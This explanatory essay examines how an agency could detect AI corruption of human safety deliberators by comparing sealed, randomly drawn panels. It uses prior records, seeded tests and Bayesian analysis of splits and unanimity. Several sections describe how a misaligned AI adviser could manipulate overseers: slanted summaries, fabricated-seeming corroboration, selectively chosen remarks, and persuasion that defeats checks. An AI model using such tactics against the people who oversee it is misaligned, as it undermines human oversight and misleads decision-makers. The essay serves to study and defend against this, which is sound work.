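# Detecting corruption of human deliberators by comparing independent groups

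## What the check is meant to catch

Deliberators are people whom others trust to reason about a question and whose conclusions others will act on, such as jurors, members of a medical ethics committee, or members of a commission that decides whether a new drug may be sold. Institutions that rely on deliberators have always had to worry that someone might bribe, frighten or mislead them. AI safety research has added a newer form of this worry. If AI systems can change what people think, they could corrupt the judgment of the people who decide whether those systems are safe, so someone must be able to tell whether that judgment is still sound. The main proposal is to isolate several groups of deliberators from one another, ask each group the same question and compare their answers, while also testing individual members and tracking how their views change.

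### Why some writers want people whom AI has not shaped

Developers rely heavily on human judgment to make AI systems. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes one approach, in which developers ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, train a model on the answers, and then optimise an AI system to do well by that model. In a variant called debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Training therefore rewards whatever persuades judges, which encourages honesty when judges can tell sound arguments from bad ones, but encourages the systems to exploit any biases the judges have. People also matter after training. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that machines can take over execution, verification and routine decisions, but that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the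 purposes the machines serve.

People who work with AI advisers every day may not notice their views shifting, and they cannot detect the shift using a standard that has shifted with them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, presents a thought experiment in which an AI adviser works to turn a busy politician against a longtime aide. The AI makes a false claim in the same helpful tone it has used for months of correct advice. A chief of staff, a think-tank report and many letters from constituents all seem to support the claim, though much of this material traces back to the same AI. The essay also suggests that such persuasion seldom needs an outright lie because highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest is often enough, although its author admits to not having argued this point strongly. Questioning the adviser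 directly may be a poor remedy. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that when consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers, it often responded with escalating persuasion instead of corrections.

Some writers conclude that a society should keep certain people away from powerful AI systems, or at least from AI persuasion, so that their judgment is still available when everyone else's is in doubt. Because these people would not have been exposed to the suspected influence, they could serve as a reference group with which others are compared. The wider concern about human weaknesses in dealing with AI is some years old; *Human-AI Safety*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, lists posts by Wei Dai from December 2018 onwards.

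Keeping people apart does not make them reliable. They need material to read, which someone outside has to write, perhaps with an AI system's help. The more weight their verdict carries, the more anyone with a stake in it gains by corrupting them. A small group that hears no outside criticism can also drift into error on its own, and its members bring their existing biases. *The Ineliminable Anchor* asks designers to identify the reference that a judgment needs and to establish how reliable their checking is. The second demand seems to apply to the human reference too.

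Nobody has a general method for judging whether the arguments that persuaded a deliberator on a contested moral or philosophical question were good, though that would be the simplest check. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it could arrive at truth), and that this may take at least several decades. Comparing groups is attractive because an observer can begin without such a theory, by noticing that people who started out alike have reached different conclusions.

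### Corruption, drift, honest change and error

Suppose a government agency must decide whether a company may release a new AI system to the public. The agency convenes a panel of six people and gives them the company's safety report, the results of outside tests, and a rule that the system may be released only if it is very unlikely to help anyone do serious harm. Over the following months, members change their minds or make mistakes in ways that look much the same from outside.

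Corruption is a change in someone's judgment caused by an outside influence that they would reject if they understood it. Suppose a member of a group deciding whether to release a system asks an AI assistant to summarise nine hundred pages of test results. The assistant puts the reassuring tests first and passes quickly over the failures, and after three weeks she favours release. No sentence in the summaries is false, but she would discard them and start again if she learned how the assistant had made its selection. The slant could be an unintended by-product of training the assistant to please its users. Her judgment has been corrupted even if the system is safe, because the fault is in how she reached her conclusion.

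Drift is a gradual change in judgment or standards that nobody intended and that better reasons do not explain. Suppose the panel stays in office and reviews a new system every few months. In its first year, it refuses a system that gave dangerous help in one test out of a thousand. Its standards then slip a little with each case, and by the third year it passes a system that gives such help in one test out of a hundred, though no member ever argued for a looser standard.

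An honest change of view comes from evidence or argument that the person would still endorse on full information. For example, a panel member who leaned towards release reads a late test report showing that the system's safeguards fail when users write in a less common language, and she now opposes release. She would give the same reason a year later, even if she knew everything about who wrote the report and why. A check that treated her change of view as suspect would penalise the kind of deliberation the panel exists for.

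Plain error is a mistaken judgment that comes from a person's own slip or ignorance, not from manipulation or a shift in standards. For example, a member reads "failures per hundred" as "failures per thousand" and votes to release a system he would otherwise have rejected. When a colleague points to the table, he corrects himself. Error can easily pass for manipulation. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal trial debate on a problem in theoretical computer science, in which one expert defended the true answer and another a false one. The lay judge picked the liar as the honest debater because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest expert had failed to notice and clear up. Someone who saw only the verdict might have attributed it to the liar's skill.

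The definitions of corruption and honest change both depend on what a person *would* think if she knew more, which nobody can observe directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, faces the same difficulty. It uses the term "value judgment distortion" for cases where an AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that do not reflect the user's authentic values, which are just as hard to observe. The term also covers confident moral verdicts that the user adopts without critical engagement, and in this respect it is broader than corruption as defined above. A panel member who accepts an expert's word without examining it, and who would stand by having done so, is not corrupted in the present sense. The study has the advantage of classifying the AI's own replies, whereas someone checking a panel may have only the members and what they write to go on.

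### The arrangement, step by step

To guard against all this, the agency replaces its one panel with four groups of six. It draws twenty-four people from a single pool and assigns them to groups by lot, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. If one group had all the engineers and another all the lawyers, a difference in their verdicts might only reflect their professions. The agency also needs to choose the pool carefully. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists several ways to pick out good judges, such as comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or known experts. It warns that good filters may not exist and that any filter could introduce its own bias.

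Before seeing anything of the case, each member writes down her views, and the agency stores this prior record where no one, including her, can alter it. A useful record would cover how much risk she would accept for what benefit, which kinds of evidence she trusts, and how she would decide a dozen made-up cases, because she can answer the same cases again after a year. Recording only whether she leans towards yes or no would be of little use later.

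The agency then seals the groups, meaning that no group can communicate with the other groups or with the suspected source of influence, here the company and its AI systems. The barrier against the company and its AI systems is meant to keep influence out. If someone still gets to one group, the barrier between groups stops its members from passing the effect on, so the other three verdicts remain fit for comparison. Each group receives the same question in the same words, with the same file of evidence. Identical files remove one innocent reason for groups to differ, but they also make any slant in the file a common cause, which is one influence that moves several groups in the same direction.

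Each member writes down her conclusion and reasons alone, before any discussion. Each group later submits a joint answer without learning what the other groups decided. The reasons matter because two groups can reach the same verdict on different grounds. Both may refuse release, one because it distrusts the tests and the other because it trusts them and finds the results alarming. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in government agencies, similarly suggests that in the highest-stakes decisions, procedures can require officials who receive AI advice to justify the outcome with reasons, instead of simply approving or rejecting the system's recommendation.

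An observer then compares the four answers. If groups given the same question and material reach different conclusions, that is a divergence, but by itself it proves little. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects people to go on disagreeing about which actions are good even after ideal reflection, with their biases removed and all the knowledge and time they could want. The observer therefore needs to know the ordinary disagreement rate, which is how often unmanipulated groups reach different conclusions. If such groups split on one release case in three, a split is only weak evidence of manipulation.

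The last step is to investigate the differences. Investigators can review what the odd group read and whom its members met, compare the members' present views with prior records, and show each group's written reasons to the others to see whether the disagreement disappears. Sharing the reasons ends the groups' isolation from one another, so it has to come after everything else. The agency also has to decide in advance who may act on the findings, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* stresses, and it should remember that the investigators could be corrupted too.

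*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends that AI systems fall back on inaction or further deliberation when they run into human disagreement, which may not be the best course but is hopefully safe. In the panel's case, that means no release for now. However, anyone who only wants a delay could get it by corrupting one of the four groups.

### What an observer can measure

An observer can measure how much the groups differ, how much each person has changed from her own prior record, and how well people perform on tests.

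Differences between groups can reveal an influence that reached only some of them. If only one group received slanted summaries, that group should stand out. Errors can also produce differences, because four groups are unlikely to all misread the same table, and so can drift, if the groups drifted in different directions. But an honest change of view may look the same, if one group found an argument that the others missed. The comparison also can't detect an influence that moved all four groups equally.

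Comparing a group with its own prior record requires no second group. This seems best suited to detecting drift. The panel that passed the one-in-a-hundred system in its third year can look up how it would have decided such a case in its first. The comparison could also expose corruption that affected every group, if the members wrote their records before the influence began. Someone who had already relied on AI advisers for years might record a view that was already corrupted. The comparison misses errors that were present from the start, because they produce no change. It may also show a large change when members have honestly changed their minds.

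Tests compare a judge's answer with one the tester already knows. A seeded item is a test question mixed unannounced into a judge's ordinary work. For example, the agency might slip in a file on a fictional AI system with a fatal flaw hidden in its test data, and see which members find it. Seeded items are good for catching plain error, and they could catch corruption or drift that impairs how a member reads evidence. But much of what the panel decides is a question of values, such as how much risk the public should bear for a useful product, and no tester knows the answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* runs into the same problem with filters for good judges. Ideally, such a filter would work without any independent source of truth, yet experimenters need one to find out whether the filter works.

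Where officials work alongside an AI system, their daily conduct can supplement the tests. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes random audits to find officials who approve AI recommendations faster than anyone could have checked them. It also proposes tracking how often each official overrides the system, because someone who never does so, or does so seemingly at random, is providing no meaningful oversight. These signs can show that a person has stopped exercising judgment, but they are less likely to expose a manipulated member, who may deliberate slowly and carefully.

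### What stands in for a trial

No published trial seems to have tested the whole arrangement, in which experimenters seal off several groups, try to corrupt some of them, and ask observers to identify which. The case for it has to rest on evidence about its parts. Philosophical argument bears on whether anyone can tell corruption from an honest change of mind, and probability theory bears on how much weight to give agreement between groups. Experiments in which separate groups decide the same case give some idea of how often groups ordinarily disagree, and experiments on persuasion compare people exposed to an influence with people who were not. Some professions test their own judges, and spy services have long had to cross-check agents whom the other side might have turned.

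Experimenters could test the check directly by hiring skilled persuaders to work on some of the sealed groups, and they could now use AI systems as well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed studying debate with people in place of AI debaters, because the systems of 2019 could not yet argue in natural language at the level required. The paper warned that if experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because nobody has practised lying. The same warning would apply here, since a check that catches clumsy manipulators may still miss experienced ones.

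## Arguments about whether corruption can be told from an honest change of mind

An experimenter who corrupts some groups on purpose can check whether observers identify them correctly. An agency that relies on its panels doesn't know which ones, if any, are corrupted, so it needs some reason to believe that observers could notice a difference between corrupted people and people who have honestly changed their minds. A few AI safety researchers have argued about this since 2018, mostly in informal exchanges. They were usually discussing an AI system that learns from people or protects them, but their arguments apply fairly well to an agency comparing panels.

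### When everyone moves in the same direction

In 2018 Wei Dai proposed that an AI system might learn human values from idealised people, who live in a safe and familiar environment and meet unfamiliar experiences only when they are ready. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, restated the proposal in a newsletter summary. In his version, the AI would learn mostly from real people, but would set their values aside as corrupted if they met situations they had never encountered before and began to contradict one another a lot.

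Dai replied that the system should not wait for this alarm, because real people could all be corrupted in the same direction. Shah said he had meant much the same and changed his summary so that the AI would react when real people's preferences departed from those of the idealised people. An agency could easily make the mistake they corrected by treating agreement among its panels as proof that none had been corrupted, when a common cause could have moved them all. Their agreement should reassure the agency only to the extent that such a cause is unlikely.

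Panels can also contradict each other when nobody has corrupted them. Dai compares human judgment to machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. He suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small range of familiar situations, and that outside it their value judgments are more or less random. If he is right, two honest panels facing a very unfamiliar question could contradict each other because neither had a settled view to begin with.

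Shah also doubted idealised people because, in many circumstances, he would trust those who are actually in a situation over those who reason about it from afar. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. Hitchens presumably knew beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but only the experience changed his mind. Dai answered that idealised people could choose to have such experiences once they had found a safe way, and Shah came to accept this reply. The reply helps less with a sealed group, because the seal is meant to keep some experiences out. For example, members of a sealed group who must decide how much people may rely on AI advisers will never have relied on one for a year. If they disagree with people who have, those people may know something that the group doesn't.

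### Intuition and reasoning within one person

Another participant in the 2018 discussion thought that moral reflection was the dangerous part of human judgment and that gut feeling protected against it. Someone might reason their way to a theory on which killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and only the feeling that so much killing is wrong would stop them. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and are unreliable outside it. He imagined a player who discovers that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures, and must decide whether to shut the game down. He argued that leaving it running is not a safe default, because if shutting it down is right, the player could waste a great deal of resources that might have done more good elsewhere.

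Dai came to see intuition and explicit reasoning as checks on each other. When they disagree, a person feels confused, which is a warning that something may be wrong. This is much like comparing two groups, and it can fail in the same way, since people who want to believe something often find that their feelings and their arguments both support it. A person can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai thought the check might often work against human manipulators, though he cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where it fails, and he doubted that it would work against much stronger attempts. Shah was more hopeful about explicit reasoning. He argued that people who reason carefully can often tell when they are out of their depth, and that such reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved.

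An agency could make some use of this by asking each panel member to record her gut reaction separately from her reasoned conclusion. If a member felt uneasy about release for months, then stopped, and can't point to anything she learned in the meantime, someone should ask her why. But a patient manipulator would presumably work on her feelings and her arguments together.

### Christiano's argument for the defender

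Dai put a hard case to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In it, an attacker tells his AI assistant to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps over a very long period, to maximise the chance that Christiano adopts a certain moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The messages would look like an ordinary conversation about ethics. They might rest on a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his own AI could recognise as false. Dai asked how any automatic filter would distinguish this from a sincere conversation.

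Christiano would look at a message's effect on the reader, which doesn't require working out whether the speaker is sincere. He thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one he expects to mislead the reader most, an equally skilled defender who sees that message can predict the same effect.

He works this out for a simple case. Let X be the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation. Nobody can carry out ideal deliberation, so a defender (in Christiano's version, the person's own AI) observes X′, the judgment the person actually reaches. The defender uses X′ to form X″, its best guess about X, and acts on that guess. An attacker who wants to change what the defender does sends the person a message M that will distort X′, hoping that X″ will change as a result.

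Christiano claims that if the defender knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot push X″ in any direction that he can predict. He leaves out the derivation, but it is short. It uses the law of total expectation, by which the average of a good reasoner's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, equals her present estimate. Write I for what the attacker knows. The attacker chose M using only I, so M carries no further news about X for anyone who already knows I. Averaging over the ways the person might respond to the message gives

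E[X″ | I, M] = E[X | I, M] = E[X | I].

The last term does not contain M, so the attacker should expect the defender to end up, on average, where it would have ended up anyway, whichever message he sends.

Suppose X is a panel member's ideal estimate of how safe a new AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and X′ is the estimate she actually gives. If a slanted summary adds 20 points to everyone's estimate, a defender who knows this can subtract 20 and lose nothing. If it adds between 10 and 30 points, the defender can still correct for the average but will be less certain of the result. If it leads every reader to answer 90, whatever she would otherwise have thought, X′ contains no information about X and the defender must rely on what it knew before. Christiano notes that when a message moves X′ in a predictable direction, the defender knows that X′ has become less informative about X.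 An attacker who can't control the defender's conclusion can therefore still make the panel's judgment useless, which is enough if he only wants a delay.

The argument depends heavily on equal knowledge, and Christiano himself lists complications. Nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that would produce X. For an AI, deferring to a person differs from treating her judgment as one more piece of evidence. Other people's behaviour also bears on X, and the attacker may know things about those people that the defender does not. An agency that seals its panels off from AI would also need someone outside the panels who understands AI persuasion as well as the attacker does, so that it could discount the effects of that persuasion. That would probably have to be another AI system, which the agency would have to trust.

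### When the defender cannot see what the attacker left out

Christiano concedes that one form of attack is harder to deal with. The attacker samples a few remarks that a person might naturally make, sends the one that moves the listener furthest towards X, the conclusion he wants, and repeats the process. An honest speaker could have made any of these remarks, and an unselected series of them would have led to a conclusion the listener would endorse. But selection pushes every small error in the same direction, so the errors add up.

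To see how quickly this can happen, suppose that each natural remark shifts a listener's estimate by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If an attacker always picks the most favourable of five such remarks, each pick raises the estimate by about 1.2 points on average. After twenty selected remarks the estimate has risen by about 23 points, whereas twenty unselected ones would seldom have moved it more than nine in either direction. A defender who knows that natural remarks average out to zero would soon become suspicious, even though no single remark reveals the attack. Christiano similarly expects a defender to notice after a few instances that the errors favour one conclusion surprisingly often.

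Corruption is hard to tell from an honest change of mind when the defender does not know what natural conversation would have produced. If the evidence favours release, for example, honest remarks would also push the listener upwards by about a point each time. The defender can tell which of two remarks is more persuasive, but only the attacker saw the remarks he discarded, so the defender can't tell whether the ones it sees are surprisingly persuasive or whether any sensible discussion would have gone the same way. Christiano thinks this problem can arise only where the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender does not, or where someone has chosen to defer to a process involving other people because they don't trust an AI to decide alone. An agency that convenes human panels because it doubts its AI systems is in the second position.

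Separate groups might supply part of what the defender is missing. If nobody has interfered with three of the four panels, their discussions show what people say about the case when no one is selecting the remarks. An investigator could then compare the fourth panel's discussion with these to see whether the arguments it heard were unusually one-sided. Three discussions are a small sample, and one panel may hear better arguments than another by luck. Still, being able to compare discussions is a better reason for the agency to keep several panels than being able to count their votes.

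### Comparing a person with other versions of herself

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a similar comparison in which the groups are imaginary. Their main subject is how to make an AI report what it knows, for example that someone has tampered with a security camera. In an appendix, they assume this problem is solved and ask how honest answers to simple questions could guide an AI on matters people do not yet understand.

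Christiano and colleagues propose that a person ask the AI what would happen to various people over the next day, instead of trying to say what the distant future should be like. She then picks the person whose decisions she would trust most, usually a version of herself who has stayed safe and well. That person picks another, and so on through a long chain, with the AI predicting each choice. The AI then acts on its prediction of what the last person would want. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each step could carry the whole chain off course, but they reply that ordinary life already has this risk, since people's choices each day help decide who they will be the next.

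A manipulator could also distort the chain without anyone in it noticing. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over her thinking during those years and find nothing wrong with it.

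They suggest comparing her with the people she might have become. Before she watched the advertisement, she had no strong preference about which of many advertisements she saw. The AI can consider all the versions of her who would have watched different ones. Nearly all of them regard a life of making paperclips as a bad outcome, and only the version who saw the one the marketer chose disagrees. She doesn't have to know how the advertisement worked, or even that anyone manipulated her. The method relies on subtle manipulation being rare, since it happens only when someone has chosen their actions very carefully.

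The reasoning behind sealed groups is much the same, but the agency is at a disadvantage. Panels drawn by lot differ from the start, whereas the versions of one person are identical until they see different advertisements, and an AI could in principle consider far more versions than an agency could convene panels. But the panels are real, and anyone can question them. The appendix's proposal needs an AI that can work out what people would have concluded in circumstances that never arose, including ones in which an adversary had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible but far from certain, and say the idea needs much more work.

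Christiano and colleagues also describe a case in which the unusual group is right. Suppose that people breathing a slightly altered atmosphere seem well at first but slowly lose their reason. An AI comparing many possible atmospheres would find that most lead to madness, and might conclude that the few people who stayed sane in normal air had gone wrong. The comparison alone can't show whether a group is unusual because somebody manipulated it or because only that group had the conditions that good reasoning needs. Christiano and colleagues would presume in favour of the average result unless there was evidence that one group's situation was the most like those to which humans are adapted. They would not give similar weight to whatever would have happened by default, because an adversary may already have shaped that.

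An agency could adopt a similar rule. If three panels used an AI assistant and the fourth worked from paper files, the agency should not accept the three panels' conclusion merely because they outnumber the fourth. The rule is less useful when all the panels worked under equally unfamiliar conditions, and a familiar setting can preserve existing prejudices.

### Whether sound groups should agree at all

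All these comparisons depend on the assumption that unmanipulated people would mostly reach similar conclusions. On questions of fact they often should, given enough evidence. On moral questions, many philosophers describe good reasoning as a search for reflective equilibrium, where a person's principles fit with her judgments about particular cases. For example, someone who believes that average well-being should be as high as possible may find a case where this principle seems to require something terrible. She must then change the principle or give up her judgment about the case. Two careful people who reason this way may not reach the same conclusions.

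Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the idea with a computer simulation. Each case in their model has five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of one central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it and still fall under the principle. There are 128 such principles, excluding trivial ones that accept or reject everything. Each simulated reasoner starts with a principle, considers the cases one by one, and has intuitions about some of them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the reasoner can drop the intuition, change the central case, change the limit or put the case off until later. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every reasoner is certain to reach an equilibrium of its own.

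The two philosophers ran groups of ten reasoners who did not communicate. When the reasoners began with different principles, each group reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Reasoners who began with the same principle agreed more, but they still tended to reach different equilibria. This tendency was stronger when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another choice to make. They agreed often only when they also considered the cases in the same order, resolved conflicts in the same ways, ranked the features alike and had intuitions about the same share of the cases. Even then, agreement was not guaranteed, and the philosophers think it very unlikely that real people would meet all these conditions.

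The result doesn't show how often real panels would differ, which would take experiments with people to measure. The simulated reasoners never reconsider a case once they have classified it, and they count as agreeing only if they share exactly the same principle. Two panels that must answer yes or no on whether to release an AI system will agree far more often than the simulated reasoners do, if only because there are just two possible answers. But the simulation suggests that the reasons behind the panels' verdicts could differ widely without any manipulation, and that giving panels the same file and question will not by itself prevent this.

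Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that reasoners would converge much more quickly and reliably if they told one another about their principles and cases. If so, isolating the groups, which protects sound groups from a corrupted one, also prevents exchanges that would have helped the sound groups agree.

Looking for a group whose views have settled does not help either. The essay *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that a morality in reflective equilibrium has been judged only by its own standards, since a person stops revising her morality once it no longer gives her any reason to change it. Many different end states would pass that test, including terrible ones. Errors along the way make a bad one more likely, and they can still leave a person consistent and content. For example, someone trying to balance the preservation of human cultures against individual freedom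 can make her task much easier by dropping one of the two, and she is unlikely to take it up again. She may also become so taken with an imagined future that she forgets her objections to it.

One suggestion for AI systems that revise their own values is to run more than one and keep an unrevised copy for comparison, so that a lost value shows up as a difference between the two. Nobody can copy a person, but a panel's prior record could partly serve as the reference. A difference from that record could reflect honest learning as well as a lost value, so an investigator could also explain the panel's reasons, step by step, to people who resemble the members as they were at the start, and see whether they accept each one. But Christiano's harder case applies here too, because a manipulator can lead people astray through steps that each look reasonable.

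The person who suggested the reference copy also argued that an equilibrium means much more when a varied group reaches it than when one mind does. A critic replied that agreement among people impresses us because they have probably considered more options than one person would and argued productively about them. A group of AI systems might agree without doing either, and the critic saw no reason to expect these benefits outside human groups until someone can say what produces them there. The proposer accepted that groups can agree in bad ways, but still thought them better than a single mind. The critic's point seems to apply to some human panels too. If five members followed a confident chair, their unanimity adds very little to the chair's opinion. Before giving weight to a panel's agreement, an agency would do well to check whether the members considered any alternatives.

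### Who compares the groups

Whoever compares the groups can be corrupted too, and may be the easiest target. A corrupt observer could dismiss a real warning as ordinary disagreement, or discredit a sound panel by calling its verdict suspicious. Dai raised a similar worry about Shah's hope that the people who supervise AI systems could be trained to avoid common human weaknesses. He thought giving supervisors so much power would carry a high risk of corrupting them, and that it would be hard to find training that reliably prevented this.

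Christiano and colleagues offer a partial answer. They worry that it might be easier for an AI to manipulate people into being pleased with its work than to do the work well. They therefore separate the person who judges a possible future from the people who live in it, so that an AI cannot get a better evaluation by making those people easy to satisfy. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the judge may have different preferences from the people whose lives she is judging.

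For an agency, this would mean choosing observers who have never dealt with the company or seen any of the material the panels received. They could begin by comparing only the verdicts, without knowing which panel gave which. But they can't investigate a difference without reading the panels' reasons, and an argument that corrupted six careful people may well corrupt a seventh. The agency could give each panel's reasons to a different reader and ask the readers to report separately. Somebody would then have to compare those reports and could be corrupted too, though each added layer may mean that an attacker has to reach more people.

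### Whether anyone would believe a sound group

Dai also fears that the mere possibility of very powerful persuasion could stop people from learning from one another. If Alice can't tell whether Bob, or an AI acting for him, is reasoning in good faith or trying to manipulate her, she has good reason not to listen. Small groups whose members trust one another could go on thinking but could not pass their discoveries on to the rest of the world.

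Filters might make this worse. Dai imagined an AI that models what an uncorrupted person would naturally say and flags anything unusual as a sign of corruption. People honestly change their minds in unexpected ways, so the filter would have to predict those changes too. A person's own AI might warn him that voicing a surprising conclusion would make others more likely to block him. Moral progress would then depend on which changes of mind the filters could predict. If the first filters were poor, people might never improve them, because any proposal for a better filter could be part of an attack.

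Christiano said that he had no such filter in mind. He would rather examine why a particular message misleads than judge whether its sender has been corrupted. He would also let people put off much of their moral deliberation until a dangerous period of rapid technological change was over. In the meantime, their AI systems would refuse to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. His main worry was that people might not wait, and might go on arguing online without protection. He also worried that communities might not be able to recover their trust in one another afterwards. Waiting would also do little for an agency that has to decide about a particular system this year.

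The harm that distrust does to a sound panel probably depends on whether others can test what the panel has found. If it discovers that a system's safeguards fail in a less common language, it can tell others which test to run, and they can confirm the result without trusting the panel. If it concludes instead that the public should bear less risk than everyone had assumed, it can offer only an argument, which a cautious outsider may refuse to read. The agency could present that argument to a newly drawn group, together with the best objections from the other panels, but if the argument is manipulative, this would expose one more group to it.

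## What agreement and disagreement between groups prove, in probabilities

An agency that cannot judge the arguments its groups heard can still count their verdicts. How much it can learn from the count depends on how often sound groups would have produced the same count. The agency can calculate this using probability theory and a few assumptions about how the groups behave.

### A worked example with three groups

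Suppose the agency asks three sealed groups whether an AI system is safe enough to release. An uncorrupted group gives the right answer with probability 0.8, and uncorrupted groups make their mistakes independently. A corrupted group always gives the wrong answer. Before hearing any verdict, the agency thinks there is a 90% chance that no group is corrupted, a 5% chance that exactly one is, and a 5% chance that a common cause has corrupted all three. These numbers are invented for illustration.

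Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such beliefs. The agency multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of seeing what it saw if that possibility were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Say the groups split two against one. Three clean groups agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so they split with probability 0.48. If one group is corrupted, all three agree only when both clean groups also get the answer wrong, which has probability 0.2² = 0.04, so they split with probability 0.96. Three corrupted groups never split. The agency therefore gets

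P(one corrupted | split) = (0.05 × 0.96) / (0.90 × 0.48 + 0.05 × 0.96) = 0.048 / 0.48 = 10%.

If the groups are unanimous instead,

P(all corrupted | unanimous) = 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.52 ≈ 9.6%.

A split doubles the chance that one group is corrupted, and unanimity nearly doubles the chance that they all are. Unanimity also almost rules out a single corrupted group, cutting that chance to 0.4%. But the chance that nobody is corrupted stays at 90% either way. The agency can therefore use the comparison to decide which kind of corruption to look for, but not to judge whether there is any. The chance stays at exactly 90% only because of the particular numbers in this example. The comparison would be weak evidence of corruption anyway, because groups that are right 80% of the time split in almost half of all cases without any manipulation.

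If clean groups are instead right with probability 0.98, they split only 5.9% of the time. After a split, the same calculation gives a 49% chance that one group is corrupted and a 51% chance that none is. After unanimity, there is a 5.6% chance that all three are corrupted, barely more than the agency started with, and a 94% chance that none is. The agency therefore learns a good deal from either result.

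### How the ordinary disagreement rate decides what a split means

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Let d be the ordinary disagreement rate, the probability that clean groups split, and let s be the probability that they split when one of them is corrupted. Then the odds that one group is corrupted, against none, change by a simple factor:

odds after a split = odds before × (s / d).

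In both versions of the example s is close to 1, so the factor by which a split multiplies the odds depends almost entirely on d. That factor is 2 when d is 0.48 and 17 when d is 0.059. The table shows the same calculation for four levels of reliability, all with the same prior odds.

| Chance that a clean group is right | Ordinary disagreement rate | Chance that one is corrupted, after a split | Chance that all are corrupted, after unanimity |
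|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 72% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.80 | 48% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 27% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.98 | 6% | 49% | 6% |

The last column never drops below the agency's initial 5%. In this model, groups corrupted by a common cause always agree, so agreement cannot be evidence against a common cause. Even if clean groups never made a mistake, unanimity would leave the chance of a common cause at 5.3%.

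An agency that wants to treat splits as evidence of corruption should therefore ask its groups questions on which sound people seldom disagree. "Is this system safe enough?" is probably a poor choice. "Did the system give dangerous help in more than one test in a thousand?" is better, though it covers less of what the agency wants to know. The agency also has to measure d, since a wrong guess would make its answer wrong too, and it should do so on cases as hard as the real one. If it used easier cases, it would mistake disagreement caused by a hard question for corruption.

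The prior odds also matter. If the agency had started with a 1% chance that one group was corrupted and a 1% chance that three were, a split among groups that are right 98% of the time would raise the chance of one corrupted group to 15%, compared with the earlier 49%. Screening people for a rare fault has the same problem.

Assuming that a corrupted group always gives the wrong answer overstates how well the check works. A company that wants its system released will push for "yes" whether or not "yes" is correct. If "yes" is correct half the time and clean groups are right 80% of the time, a corrupted group often agrees with the clean ones, and s, the probability of a split when one group is corrupted, falls from 0.96 to 0.66. A split then raises the probability that one group is corrupted from 5% to only about 7%.

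### Which group to suspect

With two groups, the agency could notice a disagreement but could not tell which group was corrupted. If one group answers "yes" and the other "no", and each was equally likely to be a target, the agency's evidence fits corruption of either group equally well. It would need other evidence, such as the members' prior records or a log of who visited them.

A third group can break the tie if at most one group is corrupted and clean groups always answer correctly. The two clean groups then agree on the right answer, and the odd group is the corrupted one. If clean groups can make mistakes, a split no longer proves that the odd group is corrupted. In the example with groups that are right 80% of the time, the odd group has a 6.7% chance of being corrupted after a split, and each of the other two has a 1.7% chance. A corrupted group can be in the majority if a clean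 group mistakenly gives the same answer. It is still sensible to start an investigation with the odd group, but an agency that threw out its verdict as corrupt would be wrong about the corruption fourteen times in fifteen. With groups that are right 98% of the time, the odd group has a 47% chance of being corrupted.

The majority's answer may also deserve less confidence than it seems to. List's *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* reassesses a formula by the mathematician Condorcet for jurors who are equally competent and vote independently. By that formula, the chance that the majority is right depends on how many more votes it has than the minority, whatever the total number of votes. If both answers were equally likely at the start and nobody is corrupted, a vote of two to one or ten to nine among groups that are right 80% of the time gives 80% confidence in the majority, the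 same as a single group's verdict. A vote of three to nothing gives 98.5%. In the worked example, the possibility of corruption lowers this to 89%, mostly because of the common cause.

Repeated cases provide stronger evidence of corruption than a single case. Suppose the same three groups decide three cases, and group A stands alone against the other two each time. If no group is corrupted, A stands alone in a given case with probability 0.16. If A is corrupted and always wrong, it stands alone whenever both other groups are right, which has probability 0.64. Each lone dissent therefore multiplies the odds that A is corrupted by four, and three of them raise the probability from 1.7% to 53%. This calculation assumes that A's honest mistakes in different cases are unrelated. A group with an unusually low tolerance for risk would also stand alone repeatedly, even if nobody had manipulated it.

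### Guarantees when only a few observers are corrupted

All these answers depend on prior odds that the agency may have no good way to choose. Some results in computer science give a guarantee without prior odds, as long as the number of corrupted observers stays below a fixed limit.

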